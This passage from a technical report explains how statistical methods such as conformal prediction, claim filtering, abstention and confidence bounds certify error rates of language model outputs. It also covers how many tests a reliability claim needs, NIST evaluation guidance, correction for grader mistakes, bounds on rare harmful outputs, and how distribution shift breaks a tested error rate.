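With 99 graded cases and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option whose probability is at least 0.15. It might return one option for an easy question and three or four for a hard one.

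The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that someone could shuffle the old and new cases together without changing their joint probability. Put the new question's score for its correct option alongside the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The returned set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. For any n that is large enough for the target, the same argument gives

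1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

so average coverage with 99 cases is between 90% and 91%. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, prove the version of this result that applies to generated text.

The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the score. Even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be so large that they told the user almost nothing. A score that separates correct options from incorrect ones well makes the sets smaller. A 10% error target needs at least 9 graded cases, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer cases, k is larger than n and the system has to return every option.

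The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, but an institution will normally have just one. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of a single threshold follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance that this coverage is below 85% is about 6%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

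### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Nobody can list all the possible biographies of a person, so returning every acceptable option doesn't work for long texts. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto proposed deleting uncertain claims instead, a method known as conformal factuality. Software splits an answer into claims, gives each an uncertainty score and deletes those above a threshold. Coverage is then the share of answers in which every remaining claim is correct.

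Suppose an answer has five claims with uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the third and fifth are false. Any threshold below 0.20 removes both false claims but also removes the true fourth claim. To calibrate the filter, an analyst records the lowest score of any false claim in each graded answer, which is 0.20 in this example. With 99 graded answers and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 10th smallest of these values. By the same ranking argument, there is a 90% chance that all false claims in a new answer score above the threshold.

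Rubashevskii and colleagues reran this method on long answers from small open-weight models, with 300 answers on each of eight topics such as biographies, cities and films. They set a coverage target of 80% and averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the data. Coverage was 80% for both Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B, as the theory predicts. But the filter deleted 84% of Mistral's claims and 83% of Gemma's, including more than 80% of the correct ones. The average Mistral answer kept 3.7 claims. Only about 19% of Mistral's claims were false before filtering, so roughly four out of five of its deleted claims were true.

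The losses are this large partly because one false claim left in an answer makes the whole answer count as an error. If ten claims remained and each had an independent 2% chance of being false, only 82% of answers would be entirely correct. The scores were also weak. The best of the six that Rubashevskii and colleagues compared reached 0.36 on a scale where a random ranking of Mistral's claims gets 0.19 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

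### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Filtering claims one by one can remove steps that the remaining claims depend on. In the standard proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from the equation "p² = 2q²". If a filter deletes the equation and keeps "p² is even", the remaining claim is true but unsupported. To prevent this, Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) proposed coherent factuality, which requires each remaining claim to be correct and to follow from other remaining claims. They represent an answer as a graph that links each claim to those it depends on, and keep a claim only if it and everything it depends on pass the threshold.

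This makes filtering stricter. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) applied the method to solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 202 competition mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims each, and 81% had no errors, but filtering with a 97% target left an average of only 0.73 claims per problem.

The original method scores a claim by how often the model repeats it when it solves the problem again, so it gives low scores to correct but unusual steps. One solution had 12 claims, all correct, but relied on Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model seldom used them in its other attempts, and at a 94% target the filter deleted all 12 claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead trained a score on 30 features of each claim, including its position in the graph and its consistency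 with earlier steps. Their method kept nine of the 12 claims.

Across all the problems, the trained score raised the average number of claims kept at the 97% target from 0.73 to 1.76, with coverage up to half a percentage point below the target. The method still kept only about a quarter of each solution, and it deleted everything at targets of 98% and 99%. On FELM, a set of 710 problems with shorter chains of reasoning, the trained score kept more claims at some targets and fewer at others. The calibration sets contained too little information about errors to support the strictest targets, because there were so few mathematics problems and only a fifth of the solutions contained errors.

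### Choosing among complete answers

Another way to avoid fragments is to generate several complete answers and discard the doubtful ones whole. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 answers to each question. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each claim is correct, assuming the claims before it are, and the product of these estimates is the answer's score. The system then picks at random from the answers whose score reaches a threshold. "Posterior" refers to the model's distribution of answers given that the score reaches the threshold.

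Because every answer might fail, the method gives "I don't know" a fixed starting weight of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the 20 answers. If four of them pass, their combined weight is 0.18, and the system abstains with probability 0.1/0.28, or about 36%. If all 20 pass, it abstains 10% of the time, and if none pass, it always abstains.

To find the threshold, Emmenegger and colleagues calculate for each of n graded questions the probability that the system would return an answer with a false claim. This probability can briefly rise as the threshold rises, because a stricter threshold may remove a correct answer before a wrong one. They therefore use the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one, which they write H̄. The system uses the lowest threshold for which

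(sum of H̄ over the n questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen question as a failure. The guarantee is exact when the answer is chosen from the 20 already drawn, and approximate when it is newly drawn from the model's full distribution.

In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on biographies of 682 people and other entities and on 500 mathematics problems, posterior sampling and claim filtering both kept the error rate within the target. On mathematics, claim filtering left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while the solutions that posterior sampling did return became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, a judge model gave claim filtering better marks overall because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. When refusals were excluded, the biographies from posterior sampling lost less quality as the target rose. No people rated the answers,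 so it isn't clear which method users would prefer.

### Guaranteeing the accuracy of the answers given

Posterior sampling counts "I don't know" as correct, and claim filtering counts an answer as correct after deleting all of its claims. The overall error rate can therefore be low even when the error rate among the answers users receive is high. Conformal abstention (Yadkori et al., 2024) has this limitation because it controls the probability that a system both answers and is wrong. If that probability is 5% and the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

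Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to guarantee accuracy among the answers given. An operator first chooses what share of questions the system should answer, and the conformal threshold ensures that it answers at least that share on average. Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound on accuracy:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) × (c/n) / (a + 1/(n + 1))

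Here a is the chosen share of questions to answer, c is the number of correct answers among the n calibration cases, and 1 − β is a slightly cautious estimate of the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. Suppose 60 of 99 calibration answers are correct and the operator wants to answer half of all questions. If 42 of the 50 least uncertain answers are correct, 1 − β is 42/61, and the bound is

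(42/61) × (60/99) / 0.51 ≈ 0.82

The formula uses the calibration accuracy, 60/99, as the model's true accuracy, but it is an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 55%, the same calculation would give 74%. The bound on accuracy is therefore weaker than an ordinary conformal guarantee, although the bound on the share of questions answered is sound.

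Xu and colleagues tested small open-weight models on six question sets covering general knowledge, science and reasoning. Even their best uncertainty score, which uses the model's internal activations, gave an average accuracy of only 75% on the questions answered. For a given share of questions answered, conformal abstention can only select the answers with the lowest uncertainty, so its accuracy depends on how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

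### Sets of answers and the chance that the right one is missing

A system can also return several candidate answers and guarantee that at least one is correct. This suits a user who can check the candidates, such as a programmer with tests to run. But the model may never have produced the right answer. If the samples contain it for only 70% of questions, no selection from them can reach 90% coverage.

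Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, solve this by adding an extra option, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not yet given. A set that includes it is always right but tells the user very little. In the example, "everything else" would have to appear on at least 20% of questions to raise coverage from 70% to 90%. The aim is to use it only where it is needed, which depends on the missing mass, the probability that the right answer to question x is not among the t answers sampled so far:

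θ(x, t) = P(right answer not among the t samples)

Suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, and the model gives them with the same frequencies. The missing mass is 0.54 after one sample, 0.32 after two, 0.21 after three and 0.15 after four. Each sample lowers it by less than the one before. Noorani and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of samples, the best policy is to keep sampling each question until the expected reduction falls below a cut-off that is the same for all questions.

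These probabilities are unknown in practice, so Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass with the same idea of Turing's that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays. In its simplest form, the estimate is the share of samples whose meaning appears exactly once. If seven of ten samples share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the estimate is 10%. The system then adds "everything else" to the sets for the questions with the highest estimated missing mass, and a conformal threshold sets the cutoff. They report that, on three open-ended tasks, this produced far fewer uninformative sets than earlier methods while keeping coverage on target.

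The estimate measures how likely the model is to give a new answer. This matches the chance that the right answer is missing only if the model's answers follow the true probabilities. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the estimated missing mass is zero, so that question is among the last to get the extra option. Calibration still keeps the average error on target, but such questions probably make up much of the remaining error.

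Sets of candidates can also be used with images. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) test their method on captions that a model wrote for photographs. The proof would apply equally to a model that generates pictures. The system could generate several, score how well each matches the request and return those that pass. It would need a calibration set of graded pictures and a reliable way of deciding which were acceptable.

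### What the average conceals

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. If coverage is 95% on a common type of question that makes up 80% of cases and 70% on a rare type that makes up the other 20%, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee, but the error rate on the rare type is 30%, three times the stated 10%.

Differences of this size occur in practice. When Rubashevskii and colleagues filtered Gemma's answers with one threshold and an 80% target, coverage was 88% for films but 65% for artworks, so the error rate for artworks was 35% instead of the 20% a user might expect.

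Users would like conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for each particular input. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that no method can provide this exactly from a finite number of cases without further assumptions. Suppose a narrow kind of question makes up one in 100,000 cases, and the model's most confident claims on it are always false. A calibration set of 99 cases has a 99.9% chance of containing no such question, so it would almost certainly look the same whether or not the problem existed. A method that promised 90% coverage on every input would have to allow for such a problem everywhere, and so delete nearly everything from nearly every answer, whatever the calibration data showed. Doing better requires an assumption about how errors vary, for instance that similar questions have similar error rates.

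Weaker guarantees between these extremes are possible. Ye and colleagues express them, following earlier work by Gibbs and colleagues, as a condition on weighted averages:

E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − α))] = 0

Here "covered" is 1 if the output meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't, and f(X) is a weight that depends on the input. If f is the same for every input, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If the condition must also hold when f is 1 for artworks and 0 for everything else, coverage must be right for artworks as well. Requiring the condition for every possible f would give conditional coverage for every input, so a practical method can enforce it only for a limited list of groups or features.

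The simplest approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. For Gemma's answers, this brought coverage to between 79% and 81% on every topic. But the system has to identify which group a new question belongs to, and each group needs its own graded cases. At a 90% target, splitting about 100 cases into ten groups of ten would raise the standard deviation of each group's coverage from 3 percentage points to about 8.

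Adaptive methods instead estimate a threshold from the input. Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the threshold from a numerical representation of the question. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then apply split conformal prediction to the scaled scores, using separate graded cases. Marginal coverage holds even if the network predicts poorly, because the network treats old and new cases alike. Ye and colleagues fit a threshold that varies with features such as the average score of the sampled answers. The table compares a single threshold with an adaptive one. The first row comes from Rubashevskii and colleagues and the others from Ye and colleagues, who tested general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and photo captions (Flickr8k).

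| Task | Target | Single threshold: average / worst group | Adaptive: average / worst group | Output kept, single → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 80% / 65% | 80% / 78% | 17% → 18% of claims |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 70% / 49% | 70% / 69% | 0.9 → 1.0 answers |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95% / 80% | 95% / 89% | 4.7 → 4.6 answers |
| Flickr8k | 97% | 96% / 85% | 97% / 95% | 1.8 → 1.4 captions |

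The adaptive thresholds helped the worst group in every test without much change in the total amount of output returned. On GSM8K, though, the system had only five candidates per problem, so a set of 4.6 excludes almost nothing. A simpler rule that returned a fixed number of top candidates reached 96% coverage, and 87% in the worst group, with only one candidate per problem. The TriviaQA test favoured the adaptive thresholds because Ye and colleagues measured coverage on the same two groups they had used to set the threshold. Adaptive thresholds also vary more with the choice of calibration cases. For Gemma's answers, the standard deviation of coverage on a topic was typically 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for a single threshold.

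Any group that nobody defined can still have a high error rate. Operators should also measure coverage as well as rely on the proof. In the Flickr8k row, the single threshold averaged 95.6% coverage against a target of 97%, although the proof rules out a shortfall on average when old and new cases come from random splits of the same data.

### What "factual" means in the guarantee

All of these methods count an output as correct if the grader accepts it, so the guarantee covers the grader's verdicts and can be wrong if they are. If the grader accepts 5 of every 100 answers only because it missed a false claim, a guaranteed 90% may be 85%. If it instead rejects true claims, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more than it needs to.

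Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the claims and compared its labels with human judgements on 40 of them. The labels agreed well, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90, and most of GPT-4o's mistakes were marking correct claims as false. But 40 claims are too few to rule out that GPT-4o is unreliable on a particular topic. For the biographies, Emmenegger and colleagues gave their grader, GPT-5.4, the relevant Wikipedia article. A claim counted as "factual" if GPT-5.4 accepted it based on the article, so an error in the article could make a false claim count as true.

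The standard also doesn't require the remaining text to be useful. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) note in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* that coherent factuality does not require a response to be relevant to the question, so a logically consistent digression would pass. Suppose someone asks which medicines are dangerous to combine with a certain drug. If the filter deletes a correct but uncertain warning and keeps "the drug is sold as tablets", the result counts as a success under the definition of coverage. The shortened answer may be more dangerous than a refusal, because the user can't tell that a warning is missing.

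Filtered text often needs rewriting to read smoothly, and some systems use another language model for this. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that this model can introduce new false claims. The guarantee applies to the claims that passed the filter, so to cover the final text, an operator has to include the rewriting step when grading the calibration cases.

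## How many tests a reliability claim needs

A conformal threshold keeps the error rate at a target on average, but an institution relies on one system with one threshold, whose error rate can differ from that average. Measuring that rate requires testing the system on new graded cases, and the number of cases limits how low an error rate anyone can claim. The number needed also depends on whether the claim covers only the test questions or others like them, and on how often the grader makes mistakes.

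### The interval around a measured error rate

Suppose a system answers 160 of 200 test questions correctly. Its measured accuracy is 80%, and the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one point takes about 6,150 questions.

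This formula breaks down for very reliable systems. If a system makes no errors in 200 tests, the standard error is zero, as though the test had proved the system perfect. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method in 1934 that works for any number of errors. For x errors in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing x errors or fewer is exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

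Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n tests. With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claiming an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 error-free tests. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, and below 0.01% about 29,956. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation. The 95% confidence describes the test procedure. A system with a true error rate of 1% or more would get through 299 tests without an error at most 5% of the time.

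Some published bounds are stricter because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses two-sided intervals, which would require 368 error-free tests for the 1% claim.

### Allowing for a few errors

Supporting a reliability claim requires the fewest tests when no errors are allowed, but good systems often fail under that rule. The table shows how many tests it takes to claim an error rate below 1% when some errors are allowed, and how often two systems with true error rates below 1% would pass.

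| Errors allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | over 99% |

With 1,000 tests, the claim allows at most four errors. A fifth error would raise the upper bound to 1.05%, although the measured error rate would be only 0.5%. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either many more tests or a system whose error rate is much lower than the claimed limit.

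The tester has to choose the number of tests and the allowed errors in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 tests, sees one error and extends the test to 473. A system with a true error rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If a developer instead runs the 299-case test on 14 versions of a system that each have a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

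The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 test cases are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the system gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, there are only 30 independent results. Thirty error-free results support a claim that the error rate is below 9.5%, not 1%. The results also mean little if the developer trained the system on the test questions, which is why a NIST programme described in MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* keeps its test data hidden.

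### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on similar questions

A test score can describe how a system does on the questions in the test or how it would do on the larger population of questions they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

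The two need different intervals because they have different sources of uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty is that the model may answer the same question differently on another run. For generalized accuracy, there is also the chance that the test happened to include unusually easy or hard questions. If a tester runs each of K questions m times, the variances of the two estimates are

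benchmark: W / (K × m)

generalized: B / K + W / (K × m)

W is the average variance between runs on the same question, and B is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. Suppose a model always gets 140 of 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.11.

| Runs per question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalized accuracy |
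|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 points | ±4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 points |

The simple formula's ±5.5 points is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, makes the same point about the formula. Repeated runs soon give a nearly exact benchmark score, but here they hardly improve the estimate of accuracy on similar questions. Improving that estimate requires testing more questions. A tester who reports ±1.0 as the uncertainty for similar questions would understate it almost fivefold.

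Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as some pairs did in NIST's results. An office that will ask a system its own questions needs generalized accuracy, which applies only if those questions resemble the ones in the test.

### Separating difficulty from run-to-run variation

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, a technique that other fields have long used. In a simple version, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

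log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, then finds the abilities and the curve width that best fit the results of repeated runs. If a model gets most questions either right every time or wrong every time, the fitted curve is wide and most of the variance lies between questions. If it gets many questions right on about half its runs, more of the variance lies within questions. Averaging p, the chance of a correct answer, over the curve gives the generalized accuracy.

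NIST tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, so a GLMM that fits the data badly can give an interval that is too narrow. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data.

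The GLMM can also show differences between tasks with the same average score. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the logic task, the models' success varied more from run to run, so a user who asked the same question twice was more likely to get one right and one wrong answer. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for that task. On the table task, success varied more from question to question, so additional questions are more useful.

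On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A tester who uses such labels to balance easy and hard cases may therefore get a different mix than intended.

A buyer usually has one system to test and can run each question only a few times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) addresses this case with a related family of models. They treat each question's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, or from a mixture of several. The paper reports more accurate results than competing methods on real benchmark data with few runs. Such models make better use of repeated runs, but they can't substitute for testing more questions.

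### What NIST advises testers to report

NIST's more general guidance is AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, though NIST also wants it to help people who buy systems based on test reports.

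AI 800-3 recommends that testers state which kind of accuracy they measured, use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. A report that followed this advice would give the result as "80% on these 200 questions, ±3.1 points" or "80% on questions of this kind, ±5.5 points", along with the number of runs and the method used to calculate the interval.

The public could comment on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late November. That month it released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, already refers readers to the AI 800-2 draft for tests of AI agents and leaves the interpretation of results out of its own scope.

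Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and that testers should measure reliability separately. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored on twelve reliability metrics, and calls its findings preliminary. Results on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks support the argument, since two equal averages hid different levels of consistency.

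### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These intervals treat every verdict as correct, so a biased grader shifts the whole interval, and adding tests only makes the wrong answer more precise. Two numbers describe the grader. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If θ is the system's true accuracy, the accuracy the grader reports is on average

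p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Suppose a grader accepts 99% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones, and the system's true error rate is 10%. The grader accepts 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 92.1% of the answers, so the error rate appears to be 7.9%. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.921 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.69 = 0.90, the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

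This grader makes a system look worse than it is when the true accuracy is above 96.8%. A true error rate of 1% would appear as 1.7%, and a flawless system would appear to have a 1% error rate and would pass the 299-case test only 5% of the time. A person who rechecks every rejected answer can remove the false alarms, but not the wrong answers that the grader accepted. Even with this check, claiming a true error rate below 1% would take 427 tests without a confirmed error, instead of 299, because the grader catches only 70% of errors.

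To learn q₀ and q₁, someone has to grade a sample of answers by hand and compare the results with the grader's. This adds uncertainty, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include in the interval. Before small-sample adjustments, their variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of machine-graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the hand-graded sample. Suppose people grade 200 answers from the system in the example and find 20 wrong. With 1,000 machine-graded answers, the corrected error rate of 10% has a margin of 4.2 points. With 10,000 the margin is 3.6 points, and no number of machine-graded answers can bring it below 3.5. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of 4.2 points, so adding the first 1,000 machine grades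 does not make the estimate more precise.

Whether a machine grader is worth using therefore depends on its quality. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For the same number of human labels, the labels alone would have given more precise results than any of the judges with the correction. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to give more precise results than human labels alone. In simulations, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

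The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new answers as on the hand-graded ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when a tester reuses one hand-graded sample for several models. The correction divides by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the grader's acceptance rate into an 11-point error in the corrected accuracy. In one biology comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

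Fiedler got more stable results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the accuracy of the hand-graded answers and adjusts it for any difference between the grader's acceptance rate on those answers and on the full test:

θ = human-graded accuracy + λ × (acceptance rate on the full test − acceptance rate on the human-graded answers)

The analyst chooses the weight λ to reduce the variance, so a poor grader has little influence. But PPI++ needs hand-graded answers from each model. Lee and colleagues also show that the basic form of the method, with λ equal to 1, is biased when right answers are more common in one set than in the other. The older correction can handle this difference. Grading a random sample of the tested system's own answers by hand meets the need for graded answers and avoids the bias, but people must grade new answers for every system.

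### Bounds on rare harmful outputs

For some outputs, even an error rate of 0.01% is too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling. The 74% figure is sensitive to grading mistakes, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

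Nazeri and colleagues look for a guaranteed bound on the probability that a model produces a harmful output in response to a given prompt. The Clopper-Pearson method can give an upper bound from ordinary sampling. But if none of the samples is harmful, the lower bound is zero, and the tester can't tell whether harmful outputs are rare or impossible.

To get a better lower bound, they treat the model's possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The search works as follows:

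1. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers, compute the average difference in the model's internal activations.
2. Score each partial answer by how far its activations point in the harmful direction and how probable the text is.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest score by its most likely next tokens.
4. When a grader judges a partial answer harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it, because every continuation also counts as harmful.

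Suppose the search finds two harmful openings, with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.000002. The model must produce harmful output at least 0.0012% of the time. This sum can't exceed the true probability, because it includes only some of the harmful outputs and counts none of them twice. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful openings and the bound is lower but still valid. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, the bound has no 5% chance of being wrong, as long as the grader's verdicts are right.

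For one harmful request to Llama-3.2-3B, at temperature 1 and with the ten most likely tokens allowed at each step, a search that generated 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%. For a different prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion and the upper bound from sampling was 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 complete answers. Both tests left a very wide range for the true probability. The method can prove that a model is capable of a harmful output, but it can't certify that the probability is low. In both tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms.

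Angell and colleagues estimate the probability itself, using importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the altered version, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a harmful output. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it gives an estimate without a guaranteed bound. Both methods need the model's activations, which most commercial providers withhold.

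Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A bound for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a differently worded one. Angell and colleagues use their estimates for individual requests to predict average and worst-case risk on new requests, again without a guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues leave populations of prompts to future work. For a guaranteed upper limit across all the prompts a system will receive, a tester still has to sample outputs and count the harmful ones. The tester needs about three million independent outputs, all harmless, to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in a million is harmful.

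## What makes a tested error rate stop holding

A measured error rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the population of questions it was tested on. Later, users may ask harder questions or word them differently, the supplier may replace the model, and someone may look for inputs that get false answers past a threshold. An operator can notice some of these changes by monitoring the inputs, but others leave the inputs unchanged and can be detected only by grading new answers.

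### Harder or unfamiliar questions

Suppose half of the questions a system answers are routine, with a 4% error rate, and half are difficult, with a 16% error rate. The overall error rate is 10%. If difficult questions grow to 80% of the total, the overall rate rises to 13.6%, although the system handles each kind as well as before. Researchers call this change in the mix of questions distribution shift.

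*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measured how a change in question difficulty affects the error rate on multiple-choice science questions. The small model Qwen3-4B answered only when its uncertainty was below a threshold, chosen to keep errors among the answered questions at or below 10%. When the calibration and test questions came from the same mix, the error rate averaged 7.0% and exceeded 10% in 11% of repeated trials. When the threshold was calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions but tested on a set in which half were hard, the average rose to 9.9% and 47% of trials exceeded the limit. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the average was 3.4% and no trial exceeded the limit.

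"Hard" in this test meant that Qwen3-4B itself was unsure, so the design itself could have caused the failure. When another model's uncertainty defined the difficulty levels, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models. The average error rate in the main test rose by only about three percentage points, but the threshold had left little room for an increase.

A shift towards easier questions makes a threshold too strict. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of the science questions with a threshold set on science questions, but only 29% with one set on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. Qwen3-4B and a third model answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold.

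Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual texts and applied them to another, where the error rate stayed broadly in line with the targets. When an error rate exceeds its target under shifted conditions, the shift may be only part of the cause. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), conformal sets with a 10% error target had error rates under shifted conditions of 24.5% for one model and 12.1% for another, counting only the cases each model answered. The target applies to all cases, not just the answered ones, so some of the excess could have occurred without any shift.

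### Repairing a threshold after a shift

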